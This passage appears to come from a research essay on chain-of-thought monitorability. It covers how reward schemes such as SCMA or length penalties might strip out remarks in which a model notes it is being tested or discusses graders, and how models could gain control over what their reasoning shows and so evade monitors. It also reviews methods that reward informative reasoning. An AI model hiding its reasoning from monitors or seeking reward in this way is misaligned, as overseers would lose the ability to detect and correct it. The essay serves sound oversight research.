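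Anthropic had less to lose than OpenAI because its safety case for its models doesn't rely much on readable reasoning. It states in its report that monitoring reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful attempts in general. For Mythos Preview, it claims only that if the written reasoning doesn't discuss a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it.

Redwood's article on Anthropic came out before OpenAI's disclosure and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the same mistake. Outsiders can't rely on a company's intentions, or on how open its models' reasoning looks, to tell whether that reasoning was graded during training.

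### What importance scoring might remove

OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally graded reasoning in small shares of training, whereas SCMA deliberately grades it for every correct answer. SCMA's scorer penalises text that the answer doesn't need, and some of that text may be what an overseer most wants to read.

Suppose a model's solution to the duck problem includes the remark that the question looks like part of a benchmark. The remark doesn't help the model reach the answer of 18 dollars, so a good importance scorer should give it a 1. But it is useful to someone studying the model, because it is evidence that the model recognises tests.

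The table compares a 600-token answer containing a 30-token remark of this kind with the same answer without the remark. It uses SCMA's formula with α = 0.1 and an assumed score of 5 for every other chunk.

| Answer | Weighted length | Reward | Advantage in a group of these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the remark, 600 tokens | 30 × 4 = 120 | 1.08 | −1 |
| Without the remark, 570 tokens | 0 | 1.10 | +1 |

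The difference in reward is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in this group the remark determines the whole update. In real training, answers would also differ in many other ways, which would weaken the effect.

This risk is an inference from the reward formula. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and length, neither of which would reveal such a loss. The risk may also be limited. Most low-rated text is probably repetition, which no overseer would miss. A plan that produces the answer should score highly even if it is a bad plan, so importance scoring should not push the model to remove it. If the scorer inflates its grades until everything gets a 5, the pressure to cut remarks disappears along with the pressure to shorten the reasoning.

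In its article on Anthropic, Redwood expects training against reasoning to affect mainly what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to, and to do less to improve its ability to work without writing things down. If so, optional remarks would be among the first things to disappear, and these might include the comments about graders that help researchers recognise reward-seeking.

The same concern applies to methods without a scorer. SWAP penalises chunks that don't make the correct answer more likely, and a flat length penalty applies to every token. An importance scorer is better at finding text that isn't needed to reach the answer.

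### Does compression make reasoning harder to monitor?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. That comparison alone doesn't show what happens when training shortens reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by training GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions with a length penalty that took account of correctness. A language model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and for coverage (whether it contains everything the model needed to produce its output), as defined in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

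| Test | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

All three scores fell steadily, but not by much. On GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning shrank from an average of about 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell by about 8%.

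This experiment doesn't settle the question about importance scoring. An accurate scorer protects the text that an answer needs, so it might lead to better coverage than a flat penalty does. But coverage counts only the reasoning needed for the output, so a model could drop every remark about being tested and still score 4.

A more direct test would be to train one copy of the base model with plain GRPO and another with SCMA, then give both copies tasks on which the base model sometimes makes such remarks. If the SCMA copy made fewer of them but behaved the same, that would lend the inference some support. The test would need many samples, since the remarks may be rare.

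### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues also show that rewarding reasoning directly can make it more useful to a monitor. Their method needs no helper. For each prompt, the policy writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The method then measures how probable each output is after its own reasoning and after the others:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

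Here p_ik is the probability of output i after the k-th piece of reasoning, so p_ii is its probability after its own reasoning. T_i is the output's length in tokens, and n is the number of samples. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally probable after every piece of reasoning, the reward is 0, because the reasoning doesn't help predict what the model will do.

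Training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. A separate penalty limits changes in the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving its words private meanings.

On GPQA-Diamond, this training recovered 56% of the monitorability that 200 steps of compression had removed, while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability and kept 73% of the savings. For compressed models, simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the new method.

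The method had a clearer advantage on a 7-billion-parameter model that hadn't been compressed. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be safe. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Benchmark | Original model | Rewarded for informative reasoning | Rewarded for longer reasoning |
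|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 64.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 61.4% |

The reasoning became slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so extra length can't explain the gains. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Their method also rewards only information about the output, so a remark that has no bearing on the answer gets no reward here either.

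A training-only helper could serve the same goal. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a frozen Qwen model with 122 billion parameters judges a policy's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Three other models act as monitors in the evaluation, so a policy that has only learned to score well with the training judge is less likely to be mistaken for a real improvement. According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier work that directly rewarded a monitor's accuracy found only limited and inconsistent gains.

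The Google DeepMind run and these experiments both put pressure on the model's reasoning, but had opposite results. The outcome therefore depends on what the reward favours, as well as on whether the reasoning affects the reward. A blanket rule against grading the reasoning is still easier to check, and it doesn't require developers to know in advance which information they will need.

### Reasoning can change without a grader

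Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't fully protect it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that the same weights write the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can also change the reasoning. As a precaution, the Qwen Team shows its judge only the final prediction, which removes the direct pressure on the reasoning but not this indirect pressure. Redwood considers the reasoning of OpenAI's models more open than that of Anthropic's, and suspects that indirect pressure explains more of the difference than the accidental grading does.

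OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what affects monitorability across the whole of training. It measures how well a model performs without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Lower perplexity in the base model (better text prediction) and some changes in architecture improve performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but based on them the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also gathers evidence linking lower perplexity to better performance without written reasoning.

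Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed what OpenAI called a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with the company's earlier models. It could also do many more tasks without written reasoning, and had substantially more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative.

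This weakens the argument for OpenAI's rule somewhat, since a developer could follow it and still lose readable reasoning. It also makes a helper's effect harder to identify, because reasoning may become less informative during training for other reasons. Davies and Bearman recommend testing how faithfully the reasoning reflects the model's computation before and after post-training, and reporting how much better a monitor performs when it reads the reasoning as well as the actions. For a design like SCMA, running the same tests on a copy trained without the scorer would help separate the scorer's effect from other causes.
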